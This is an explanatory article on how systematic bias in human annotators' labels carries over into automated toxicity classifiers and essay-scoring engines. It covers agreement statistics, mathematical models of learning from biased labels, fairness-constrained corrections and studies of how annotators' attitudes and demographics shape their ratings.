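# How Bias in Human-Scored Training Data Carries Over into Automated Text Scoring

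## How human scores are used to train a text classifier

Automated text scoring uses a computer program to judge, for example, whether a comment is toxic, what mark an essay deserves, or whether a review is favourable. Most such programs learn from examples. People called annotators (or raters, in essay scoring) read thousands of texts and give each one a category or score, known as its label. A training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its output is close to these labels. The model can then score texts that no annotator has seen.

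Human scores of writing are inconsistent, and some of the errors are systematic. For instance, annotators may mark harmless comments in one dialect as toxic more often than harmless comments in another. This systematic error is label bias, and when a model trained on the labels reproduces it, it is inherited bias. Such models now score many people's writing. In the spring 2024 reading and language arts tests in Texas schools, an automated engine alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million written answers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

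### From a comment to a classifier

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a classifier to find personal attacks in 63 million comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss their work. They hired annotators on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower and asked them, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Each annotator also had to pass a ten-question test, and the researchers removed those whose accuracy on their test questions fell below 70%. Both steps make annotators more alike, but not necessarily more accurate.

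Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people judge whether each comment was an attack. Combining these judgements into one label is called aggregation. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, a majority vote labels it an attack, and the label doesn't show that three people disagreed. Alternatively, the label can be the share of annotators who saw an attack, here 0.7. The researchers trained models on both kinds of label, and the models trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict.

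The model breaks the comment into short sequences of characters or words and computes from them a probability *p* that it is an attack. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy, which for a comment with label *y* is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

When *y* = 0.7, the cross-entropy is smallest, about 0.61, at *p* = 0.7. If a better-informed panel would have split four to six, a model that gave *p* = 0.4 would be more accurate. Its cross-entropy would still be higher, at 0.79, because the formula's only information about the comment's true character is the original annotators' votes.

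Testing the model does not correct bias it has learned from the annotators. Wulczyn and colleagues randomly divided their comments in the ratio 3:1:1 for training, tuning and testing. The test comments were new to the model, but the same pool of annotators had labelled them, answering the same question. If that pool misreads a certain kind of comment, a model that reproduces the misreading gets a better test result than one that avoids it. The researchers openly called their model "an approximation of the crowdsourcing process", and it predicted the pooled verdict of ten annotators better than three other annotators could. They also warned that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's own community.

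### From an essay to a scoring engine

Essay scoring follows much the same procedure, with longer instructions and better-trained raters. *ASAP* is a public collection of American school essays that researchers often use to test scoring programs. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reprints the guidelines for one ASAP task, a persuasive essay by eighth-grade students. Raters read each essay once and give it a single score from 1 to 6 for their overall impression. They rely on anchor papers, which are sample essays that a committee has picked to represent each score, and they ignore errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar.

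*CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes how an engine is trained to score essays from the ACT, an American college admission test. Two raters each score an essay from 1 to 6. If their scores are within a point of each other, the label is the sum; if they are further apart, a third reader decides. The engine computes 39 features of the writing, and a regression model maps these to the label. The model's output is a decimal, so the developers choose cut points to convert it into whole scores. They set these so that the engine gives each score as often as the first rater did. If first raters give too few sixes, the engine therefore does too.

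Adding the two raters' scores is also a choice. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) notes that the official score in *ASAP* is the sum for some essay tasks and the lower or the higher of the two scores for others. Where the lower score counts, one severe rater (one who gives low scores whatever the text) can set the label alone.

Wood and colleagues trained a scoring engine on 8,862 essays and tested it on 5,128 others, written on different topics. For the quality of an essay's ideas, the two human raters gave the same score 68.0% of the time, while the engine matched one rater on 71.1% of essays and the other on 71.6%. The engine is fitted to thousands of scores, so individual raters' errors partly cancel out and its output stays close to the raters' shared scoring habits. Its higher agreement therefore does not show that it is more accurate than the raters,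 or that those habits are fair.

Testing agencies judge scoring engines by their agreement with human scorers. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine must agree with human scorers as often as those scorers agree with one another. For essays, Texas trains one model to predict the first rater's score and another to predict the second's. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) uses newer technology but also measures its models by their agreement with human raters.

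### Error rates

The basic measures for a classifier with two outputs, such as "attack" and "not an attack", come from a table of counts. Its rows use the reference labels, which are the labels the model is checked against. Wulczyn and colleagues' results imply roughly these counts for 10,000 randomly drawn comments at the threshold they chose.

| Reference label | Model: attack | Model: not an attack | Total |
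|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| Not an attack | 34 | 9,876 | 9,910 |

The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of comments in the upper row that the model marks as attacks, which is 57 of 90, or 63%. The false positive rate is the share of comments in the lower row that the model marks as attacks, which is 34 of 9,910, or 0.34%. Because attacks are rare here, even this low rate means that more than a third of the flagged comments are false alarms.

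To look for unequal treatment, an auditor computes both rates separately for each group of texts. For example, a test set might contain 900 comments in African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use, and 900 in other varieties, all with the reference label "not toxic". If a model flags 90 of the comments in the dialect and 27 of the others, the false positive rates are 10% and 3%. If annotators had wrongly labelled 60 of those 90 comments as toxic, however, the 60 would count as correct detections, and the false positive rate for the dialect would be 30 of 840, or 3.6%. The gap would nearly disappear even though the model's output was the same.

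A classifier's measured performance can depend on whose ratings it is tested against. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, trained classifiers on men's toxicity ratings of Wikipedia comments. The true positive rate was 0.46 when tested against men's ratings and 0.42 when tested against women's.

### Bias, noise, selection and disagreement

Label bias is one of several problems that training data can have, and the remedies differ. A rater who marks down misspelled essays, even though the guidelines exclude spelling, produces label bias because the error always lowers the score and always affects the same kind of essay.

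Label noise does not consistently push labels in one direction. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true on one occasion and false on another. Neither the claim nor the annotator's knowledge has changed, but the annotator may have been tired.

Biased selection of training texts can do harm even when every label is right. Attacks are rare on Wikipedia, so Wulczyn and colleagues supplemented a random sample of comments with comments from users whom administrators had blocked for attacking others. Attacks made up 0.9% of the random sample and 16.9% of the added one. The combined training data therefore overstates how often attacks occur, and the attacks it contains are mostly the kind that gets people blocked. The researchers set their threshold on random comments,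 which addresses the inflated frequency but not the skew toward that kind of attack. Selection can also make hard cases scarce, as it did when Texas retrained its scoring engine in 2024 using mainly essays and answers on which two human raters had agreed.

Sometimes, too, a text has no single right label. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor's hint that one expert codes as effective support and another as giving away the answer. Both readings are defensible, but a majority vote would record one as correct and the other as a mistake.

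### A measurement model of labelling

A column of labels does not show which of these problems it contains. Chew and colleagues borrow from psychology and survey research, where people have long treated an answer as an imperfect measurement, and split each label into parts:

observed label = true value + item difficulty + annotator tendency + situational error.

Item difficulty comes from the text and affects everyone who reads it. In one illustration, two annotators both mark a false claim that coffee cures depression as unverifiable. Annotator tendency, which includes a rater's severity, is stable across texts and occasions. Situational error varies with fatigue or distraction. The sum that includes these three terms can be applied directly to an essay mark, but for categories it describes a hidden scale that determines the probability of a correct label.

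In the equation, averaging ten annotators' scores for one text shrinks their situational errors, because these point in all directions. Their tendencies cancel only if the severe annotators balance the lenient ones. The difficulty term is identical for all ten, so averaging does not reduce it. In mathematical models of training, random and systematic errors also affect learning differently. An annotator's tendency is the same for every text, so it cannot represent a dislike of one dialect. If all annotators share that dislike, it becomes part of "item difficulty", a label that obscures the prejudice.

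A variant of the model adds a term for dislikes that only some annotators hold. It assumes that each annotator has their own true value for each text, made up of a shared value plus a stable personal deviation. For example, one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another never does, and each would stand by that judgement later. The variant defines an error as a label that the annotator who gave it would withdraw.

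Chew and colleagues tried both versions on VariErr, a dataset for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators had labelled 500 sentence pairs and written down their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators judged under blinded conditions whether each label and reason made sense.

When a label counted as an error if it differed from the consensus, errors clustered by sentence pair. The standard deviation was 0.74 between pairs, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between "trials". When a label counted as an error only if the annotator who gave it later judged it wrong, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 between pairs and rose to 1.19 between annotators. The odds of a label differing from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs, but annotators were less likely to later judge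 their own labels on those pairs wrong.

The researchers' conclusion that separate truths describe this dataset better seems too strong. With only four annotators, one unusual person can account for much of the spread. The two "trials" are two ways of coding the same annotation, not two labelling sessions, so they do not measure fatigue or distraction. The researchers also defined ambiguity from the annotators' judgements, which builds in part of its link with disagreement. In a further analysis of who accepted whose labels, the variance between sentence pairs (0.94) was close to that between judges (1.16) and well above that for particular annotator-judge pairings (0.23). By the researchers' own criterion, separate truths should have made the annotator-judge pairings matter more than the sentences. The data seem to reflect both sentences that confuse everybody and differences in how strict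 people are.

### What agreement statistics measure

Few datasets permit an analysis of that kind, and most researchers report agreement between annotators instead. The raw percentage misleads when one label is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets it out,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

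where chance agreement is what two annotators would reach by giving out labels at random, each at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators searched 50 news articles for appeals to the bandwagon effect, the pull of what everyone else believes. One found three and the other four. They agreed on 45 articles, or 90%, but chance alone would have given 87%, so kappa was only 0.23.

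Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped some texts. Like weighted versions of kappa, it can also count a large difference in scores as worse than a small one. Alpha was 0.45 for the Wikipedia attack labels.

Neither statistic distinguishes scattered disagreement from disagreement in which one annotator consistently marks more than the other. When the *BAIT* annotators looked for negativity bias, one marked 24 articles and the other 11. Kappa was a moderate 0.47, and only the counts show that one annotator had a much lower threshold.

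High agreement between raters does not rule out bias. Thomas and colleagues imagine coders who measure students' engagement by raised hands. These coders could agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who pays attention quietly. Kappa and alpha compare annotators only with one another, so they cannot detect an error that all the annotators make. If two raters each take a point off every essay in a certain dialect, they agree exactly as often as before. An engine that took off the same point would match them more closely than one that did not, and would more easily pass the agreement tests in Texas or at ACT.

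## What mathematical models show about learning from biased labels

When raters share a bias, a model trained on their scores will normally learn it, and collecting more scores from the same raters will not remove it. Both results follow mathematically from how the model is trained.

### Why a model converges on the average label

A model works from features, the properties it computes from a text, such as its words or length, so it must give the same output to all texts with the same features. Cross-entropy for a single comment is smallest when the output equals the share of annotators who saw an attack. Likewise, the average cross-entropy for all texts with the same features is smallest when the output equals the share of them that annotators labelled toxic. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output therefore approaches that share. For numerical scores, developers often minimise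 the squared difference between output and label instead, and the best output is then the average score.

Suppose that raters score 100 essays written in the same dialect and take half a point off each because of it. They also make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Averaging the 100 scores reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.8/√100 = 0.08 points, and averaging 10,000 scores reduces it to 0.008, but the average remains half a point too low in both cases.

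Random errors in yes/no labels do not cancel completely. If 90% of a set of similar texts are toxic, and annotators mislabel 20% of the toxic texts and 20% of the rest, 74% of the set gets the label "toxic" (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A model trained on such labels gives outputs closer to one half, but not past it as long as annotators are right more often than wrong. Errors in one direction can move the outputs past one half. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, a 2026 paper on programs that outline objects in pictures, reports the same contrast from earlier experiments, in which models tolerated label noise but were sensitive to even modest label bias.

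### What the features must reveal

A model can penalise a dialect only if the features it uses help to distinguish texts in that dialect from others. Suppose a fifth of the essays with certain features are in the dialect, and raters take half a point off each of these dialect essays. The model then takes a tenth of a point off every essay with those features. If the features identify the dialect perfectly, its writers lose the full half point and other writers lose nothing.

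*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) points out that removing an explicit group label from the data is largely ineffective because other features carry the same information. In written text, spelling, grammar, topics or names often reveal the author's group.

Experiments on medical images in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) support this account. Researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy, trained models on the altered labels and tested them against the original ones. When the images revealed little about group membership, the mislabelled group lost little accuracy, because the models learned from the other patients what disease looks like. The group lost more accuracy as its membership became easier to detect from the images.

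Biased labels can also enter when developers choose the threshold above which an output counts as positive. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, found that the groups' error rates depended on whether the threshold was set using biased or clean labels. The size of the affected group mattered, as did how easily the model could recognise it.

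### When one-sided errors reverse a decision

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out how much one-sided error a classifier can tolerate. One of their examples is a résumé scorer trained on a biased manager's past scores, but the model applies equally to essays that raters pass or fail.

The model has two groups of writers, A and B. In each group, the features separate strong essays, which should probably pass, from weak essays, which should probably fail. With probability *e*, an essay's true grade is the opposite of what its features suggest, so no classifier that uses them can have an error rate below *e*. Raters grade group A correctly. In group B, they fail each deserving essay with probability *v* but never pass an undeserving one.

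Let *e* = 0.1. Of group B's strong essays, 90% deserve to pass, and raters pass 0.9 × (1 − *v*) of them. At *v* = 0.3 that is 63%, so a classifier with a threshold of one half still passes strong essays. At *v* = 0.5 it is 45%, and the classifier fails them all. The decision reverses where 0.9 × (1 − *v*) = 0.5, at *v* = 0.44. In general, the reversal point is

*v* = (1 − 2*e*) / (2(1 − *e*)).

Less informative features lower it. At *e* = 0.3, the decision reverses once raters fail 29% of group B's deserving essays.

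The bias still affects the model's output below the reversal point. At *v* = 0.3, the output for a strong essay is 0.63 when it should be 0.90, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would fail it. If an engine reports a numerical score, even a small systematic deduction lowers that score, provided the engine's features can detect it.

The next table compares two classifiers on group B, where half the essays are strong. The correct classifier passes strong essays and fails weak ones, and the other fails every essay.

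| *v* | Strong essays that raters pass | Weak essays that raters pass | Correct classifier's agreement with raters | Agreement with raters if everyone fails |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 7% | 78% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 70% | 75% |

In every row, the correct classifier gives 90% of group B's essays their true grade, and the classifier that fails everyone does so for 50%. But at *v* = 0.5, a developer who tests both on new essays graded by the same raters will prefer the one that fails everyone, because it matches 75% of the raters' grades and the correct classifier matches 70%.

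Annotators can also make the opposite error and flag harmless comments as toxic. If 10% of a certain kind of comment is toxic, and annotators flag all of those and half of the rest, they label 55% toxic. A classifier with a 50% threshold will then flag every comment of that kind.

### Reweighting the positive labels

Blum and Stangl's simplest correction is to count group B's passes more heavily during training. In the example, half of each group's essays deserve to pass, so raters give group A one pass for every fail. At *v* = 0.5 they give group B one pass for every three fails, so each group B pass gets a weight of 3.

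Among strong essays, the passes now have a total weight of 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 against 0.55 for the fails. Among weak essays the figures are 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 and 0.95. The classifier passes the strong essays and fails the weak ones, as it should. If *a* is the share of passes in group A, the general formula for the weight is

*Z* = (1 − *a*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)).

A developer doesn't need to know *v* in advance, because the pass rates of the two groups determine the weight. The weight doesn't have to be exact either. In this example, any value between 1.22 and 19 restores both decisions. But the probabilities remain wrong. The output for a strong essay is 1.35/1.90 = 0.71 instead of 0.90, which matters if people use it as a score.

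The method can fail when the training data are also a biased selection. In a hypothetical case, 200 of 800 essays from group B deserve to pass, the same proportion as in group A, and the features identify them perfectly. Raters wrongly fail 100 of the 200, and 400 of the 600 undeserving essays are left out of the training set. The training set then contains 100 passes and 300 fails from group B, a pass rate of one quarter, which matches group A's. The formula therefore gives a weight of 1, which changes nothing, although half of the deserving essays carry the wrong label. With slightly more bias, an ordinary classifier would fail all of group B.

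### Three fairness constraints

A developer can instead restrict training to classifiers that treat the groups alike in some respect. There are three common constraints:

- Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups.
- Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.
- Demographic parity requires the classifier to mark the same share of each group positive.

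The developer has only the raters' labels and so must use them to calculate the true and false positive rates. Training then selects the classifier that agrees best with those labels while meeting the constraint.

The equal opportunity constraint leads to the correct classifier in Blum and Stangl's model. Raters fail deserving essays at random, so the essays they pass are a random sample of the deserving ones. The correct classifier passes 90% of that sample in group B, as it does in group A, so it meets the constraint. A classifier that fails all of group B has a true positive rate of zero for that group and can meet the constraint only by failing all of group A too.

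Suppose group B makes up a fifth of the essays and *v* = 0.5. The correct classifier agrees with 86% of the raters' labels. A classifier that fails every group B essay and classifies the rest correctly would agree with 87%, but the equal opportunity constraint rules it out. A classifier that fails every essay satisfies the constraint but agrees with only 55%, so training selects the correct classifier.

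Equalised odds, when measured against the raters' labels, rules out the correct classifier. When that classifier passes an essay that raters wrongly failed, the pass counts as a false positive. Its measured false positive rate is 10% in group A and 37% in group B, but equalised odds requires the two rates to be equal.

Blum and Stangl wrote that demographic parity also fails in this setting, but it fails only if some texts are missing from the data. Changing an essay's label does not change its features, so the correct classifier still passes half of each group, as demographic parity requires. If half of group B's deserving essays were missing and the features were perfect, it would pass a third of the remaining essays in group B and half of those in group A. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives exact conditions for demographic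 parity. When labels are wrong but no texts are missing, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity.

### The conditions of the theorem

Blum and Stangl's guarantee for equal opportunity has several conditions:

- The correct classifier marks the same share of both groups positive and has the same error rate *e*, below one half, in each.
- Within each group, neither the classifier's errors nor the raters' wrong fails depend on an essay's features.
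- Raters err only in group B, and only by failing deserving essays.
- The classifier can use group membership, either directly or by inferring it from other features.
- The training data are unlimited.

There are also two inequalities. Let *r* be group B's share of all texts, and let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of its deserving and undeserving texts that reach the training set. Then

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)β₁(1 − 2*v*) − *e*β₀] > 0

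ensures that the correct classifier agrees with the raters more often than failing everyone does, and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)β₀ − *e*β₁(1 − 2*v*)] > 0

does the same for passing everyone. If no texts are missing, the second always holds and the first becomes

*rv* < (1 − 2*e*) / (2(1 − *e*)).

The right-hand side is the earlier reversal point, which is 0.44 when *e* = 0.1. An unconstrained classifier goes wrong once *v* exceeds that point, but a constrained one goes wrong only once *rv* does. If group B is a fifth of the data, the constrained classifier never goes wrong. If group B is half the data, it goes wrong when raters fail more than 89% of deserving essays.

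Sharma and Deshpande proved that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relaxed one condition by letting *e* vary from text to text, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half.

The assumption that raters' errors do not depend on the features is harder to defend. A rater who dislikes a dialect will probably mark down essays that use more of it. If, for example, raters failed half of the deserving strong essays and none of the deserving weak ones, the correct classifier's measured true positive rate in group B would be 82% instead of 90%, and exact equal opportunity would exclude it.

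Real datasets are also limited in size. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated a related result from Blum and Stangl, that equalised odds corrects for missing positive examples. They used a model with seven parameters and set *e* at 0.4. On average, the constrained model's decisions matched the correct classifier's on 84% of cases after training on 300 examples, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000. With 3,000 examples, and no more than 20% of the minority group's positive examples missing, a model without the equalised odds constraint did better.

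### Weights derived from the closest biased labels

Jiang and Nachum begin with raters who try to be accurate but have a bias. They assume that the biased labels are as close to the truth as they can be while showing a given amount of bias. As the measure of distance they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a kind of essay truly deserves to pass with probability *t* and raters pass it with probability *b*, the divergence is

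*b* log(*b*/*t*) + (1 − *b*) log((1 − *b*)/(1 − *t*)).

Suppose that the bias is an average pass rate in group B that is too low by a fixed amount. To find the closest labels with that bias, one minimises the average divergence plus a penalty λ*b*, where λ (a Lagrange multiplier) sets the amount of bias. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

log(*b*/(1 − *b*)) = log(*t*/(1 − *t*)) − λ.

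The bias thus divides the odds of a pass by the same number, *K* = exp(λ), for every essay in group B. Giving each pass in group B *K* times the weight of a fail reverses this. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm uses weights of *K*/(1 + *K*) for passes and 1/(1 + *K*) for fails. Their general formula allows several groups and other fairness constraints, with one coefficient per constraint. They prove that training on the weighted labels is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of text become more or less common in the data.

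If *K* = 11, raters pass 45% of strong essays when they should pass 90%, because the odds of passing fall from 9 to 9/11. They pass 1% of weak essays instead of 10%. A weight ratio of 11 restores both probabilities exactly.

The same ratio of 11 would be wrong for random flipping, where raters fail deserving essays at random. At *v* = 0.5, these raters also pass 45% of strong essays, but they pass 5% of weak ones, and the ratio would raise the output for weak essays to 0.37 instead of the correct 0.10. The right weights therefore depend on how raters go wrong, which can't be determined from the overall pass rate. Dividing the odds by a constant changes the pass probability most for borderline essays and least for clear cases. That pattern is plausible for a rater who sets a higher bar for one group, but less plausible for one who fails every essay containing a particular dialect word.

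In practice λ is unknown, so Jiang and Nachum train a classifier, measure how far it violates the fairness constraint, adjust λ and recalculate the weights, then repeat these steps a fixed number of times. The search leads to the right λ only if the true labels satisfy the constraint, as Jiang and Nachum assume. For demographic parity, this means assuming that both groups truly deserve to pass equally often.

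Even with the correct λ, the guarantee can require a lot of data. For *D* features, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(4 + 2*D*)), where *n* is the number of examples. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. The bound shrinks faster if the features vary together in only a few ways, and actual performance may be better than the bound. Later trials tested reweighting on real text.

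### When the groups really differ

Blum and Stangl's equal-opportunity theorem and Jiang and Nachum's method with demographic parity both assume that the same share of each group truly deserves a positive label (equal base rates). Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings.

If 80% of group A's essays and 50% of group B's are strong, with *e* = 0.1 as before, the correct classifier's true positive rate is 97% in group A and 90% in group B. It therefore violates equal opportunity even if every label is right. In one of Akpinar and colleagues' simulations, the correct classifier marked 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority positive. A model trained under equalised odds made the correct decision for only 42% of the minority on average, even with 30,000 training examples.

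Demographic parity has a similar problem. Suppose half of group A's essays are strong but only a quarter of group B's are, and raters grade everyone correctly. If nine-tenths of strong essays and a tenth of weak ones deserve to pass, a model that passes only the strong essays is 90% accurate in group B. Jiang and Nachum's procedure would treat the gap in pass rates as bias and give group B's passes more weight. If it closed the gap by passing half of group B, it would have to pass a third of that group's weak essays, and accuracy in group B would fall to 70%.

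Blum and Stangl's reweighting is more tolerant. In the same example, it would give group B's passes a weight of 2.33. That would raise the output for weak essays from 0.10 to 0.21, but the classifier would still fail them. If 90% of group A's essays were strong, however, the weight would be 10.6, and every essay in group B would pass even though only 30% deserve to.

### Why the labels cannot reveal their own bias

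These failures all occur because biased raters and accurate raters can produce the same labels. In the example with *v* = 0.5, raters pass 45% of group B's strong essays and 5% of its weak ones. Perhaps 90% of the strong essays and 10% of the weak ones deserve to pass, and the raters are biased. Or perhaps only 45% and 5% deserve to pass, and the raters are accurate because the features mean something different in group B. Both explanations predict the same labels for every kind of essay, so no amount of this data can distinguish them, but the best decision is to pass the strong essays under the first explanation and fail them under the second.

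In the general model in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the average label for texts with features *x* is *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*), where *f* is the truth and *b* is the bias. A truth of *f* + *h* and a bias of *b* − *h* would give the same average for any function *h*, so the average labels alone are not enough to separate truth from bias. Blum and Stangl separate them by assuming equal base rates and random errors, and Jiang and Nachum by assuming that the true labels meet a fairness constraint. These assumptions may be reasonable, but they cannot be confirmed from the labels.

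Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, build the assumed bias into training. For the essays in group B, their method would amount to multiplying the classifier's output *p* by (1 − *v*) before comparing it with the raters' labels. If *v* = 0.5 is correct, the best fit for strong essays is *p* = 0.90, since 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and the best fit for weak essays is *p* = 0.10. This recovers the probabilities as well as the decisions. But if training must also estimate *v*, then *p* = 0.45 with *v* = 0 and *p* = 0.60 with *v* = 0.25 fit the strong essays equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the bias rates from knowledge of the field, or estimate them from a small set of texts with both biased and unbiased labels.

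Labels from several imperfect raters can sometimes take the place of unbiased ones. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method that works even if every source of labels is biased, provided that the sources' errors are independent given the true label and the recorded information about the text. If three raters each failed a random half of group B's deserving essays, they would often disagree, and the pattern of disagreement would help reveal how often each was wrong. But if they all failed the same essays for an unrecorded reason, their shared errors would look like correct scores.

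Trusted labels can be biased in the same way. If experts grade a sample of essays as a check, their grades show only the true scores plus the experts' own average bias. The check can reveal the raters' dislike of a dialect only if the experts do not share it.

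## Studies of how annotators differ in their scores

A bias is most likely to pass into a model when many annotators share it and the model can recognise the texts that the bias affects. To find such biases, researchers ask many people to score the same texts and compare the scores with each person's politics, attitudes, race, age or gender. In other experiments, they change the task, for example by reordering the questions.

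### Politics, racial attitudes and toxicity ratings

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 15 short online posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swearwords but no slurs. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about their attitudes. The researchers measured racist beliefs, for instance, by asking how much participants agreed that discrimination against minorities was no longer a problem.

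The table gives correlations between participants' attitudes and their offensiveness ratings. A dash means that the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
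| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variance in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59. Racist beliefs and conservative politics had a correlation of 0.70, and the researchers analysed each attitude separately, so the figures don't show how much either contributes on its own.

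Sap and colleagues also concluded that conservatives and people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the evidence from the 15 posts is weak. No attitude predicted how offensive participants found the AAE posts. Ratings of how racist the posts were correlated with racist beliefs (0.09) and conservatism (0.08, just short of significance), but each accounted for less than 1% of the variance. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

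In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling, Sap and colleagues recruited 173 workers to rate 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rated each post. This time conservatives did rate AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, with regression coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21. But these AAE posts could also contain swearing and slurs, and conservatives in the first study had objected more to swearing. For AAE posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word, the coefficient for racism ratings rose to 0.47. Some of the apparent reaction to dialect may therefore be a reaction to particular words. A model could learn either reaction, and both would penalise AAE writers who use those words.

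The participants were volunteers, and the recruitment notice may have attracted people with strong views. It encouraged conservatives and people of colour to take part, and its wording stressed free speech in some rounds and hate speech in others. The researchers asked for personal impressions and did not define toxicity. They acknowledge that people who follow the detailed definitions common in hate-speech datasets may differ less.

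### The comparison with Perspective

Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings of their 571 posts with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. They split the annotators into high and low scorers on each attitude scale and checked which group's ratings correlated more strongly with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. For AAE posts, the correlation with racism ratings was 0.22 higher for women than for men, and 0.14 higher for annotators who believed strongly in correct English than for those who did not.

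The researchers called this a pilot study, and it supports only modest conclusions. Of the 80 such comparisons they made, 13 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about four. The difference between 0.29 and 0.17 was not among the 13 (*p* = 0.056). A correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings, so if one group had rated every post a point lower, its correlation with Perspective would be the same. The result therefore doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts. It also doesn't show that Perspective learned any bias from its annotators, because the people in this study did not label its training data.

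### Race, age and gender in a representative sample

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited a sample that matched the American population in sex, age and race, though the participants were volunteers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. In one part of their dataset, POPQUORN, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Each person rated about 50 comments, so each comment received about nine ratings.

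Pei and Jurgens used a regression that adjusts for how offensive each comment is. Compared with Asian participants' ratings, Black participants' were 0.18 points higher, white participants' were 0.10 lower and Hispanic participants' were 0.41 lower. Compared with the youngest group, people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher, and those aged 25 to 39 gave ratings 0.14 to 0.19 lower. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, but non-binary participants' ratings were 0.24 lower than men's.

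These differences are less certain than they first appeared. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the regression with an added term for each annotator's personal baseline. The estimates hardly changed, but none of the differences remained significant. The original analysis had treated one person's 50 ratings as independent evidence about that person's group, although they all reflect the same person's habits. For the gap between Black and Asian participants, the correction raised the standard error from 0.045 to 0.160. The corrected 95% interval for this gap runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 points, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a fairly large one.

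Even if the racial gaps are real, they would have a limited effect on average labels. Replacing white annotators with Black annotators until the Black share of a pool rose from an eighth to a half would raise the average rating by about 0.11 points on the five-point scale.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their participants' ratings with the comments' original scores from an earlier dataset, Ruddit. The correlation was 0.66 for the average rating by white participants and about 0.4 for Black and for Asian participants. They inferred that white people had probably done most of the original labelling. But white participants were the majority, so their averages draw on more ratings and contain less random error. A representative sample of nine Americans might include six white people and one Black person. If one treats the study's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 as the reliability of a single rating,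 the reliability of an average of six is 0.71. The expected correlation for one rater would then be 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71) = 0.42, even if both groups saw the comments the same way.

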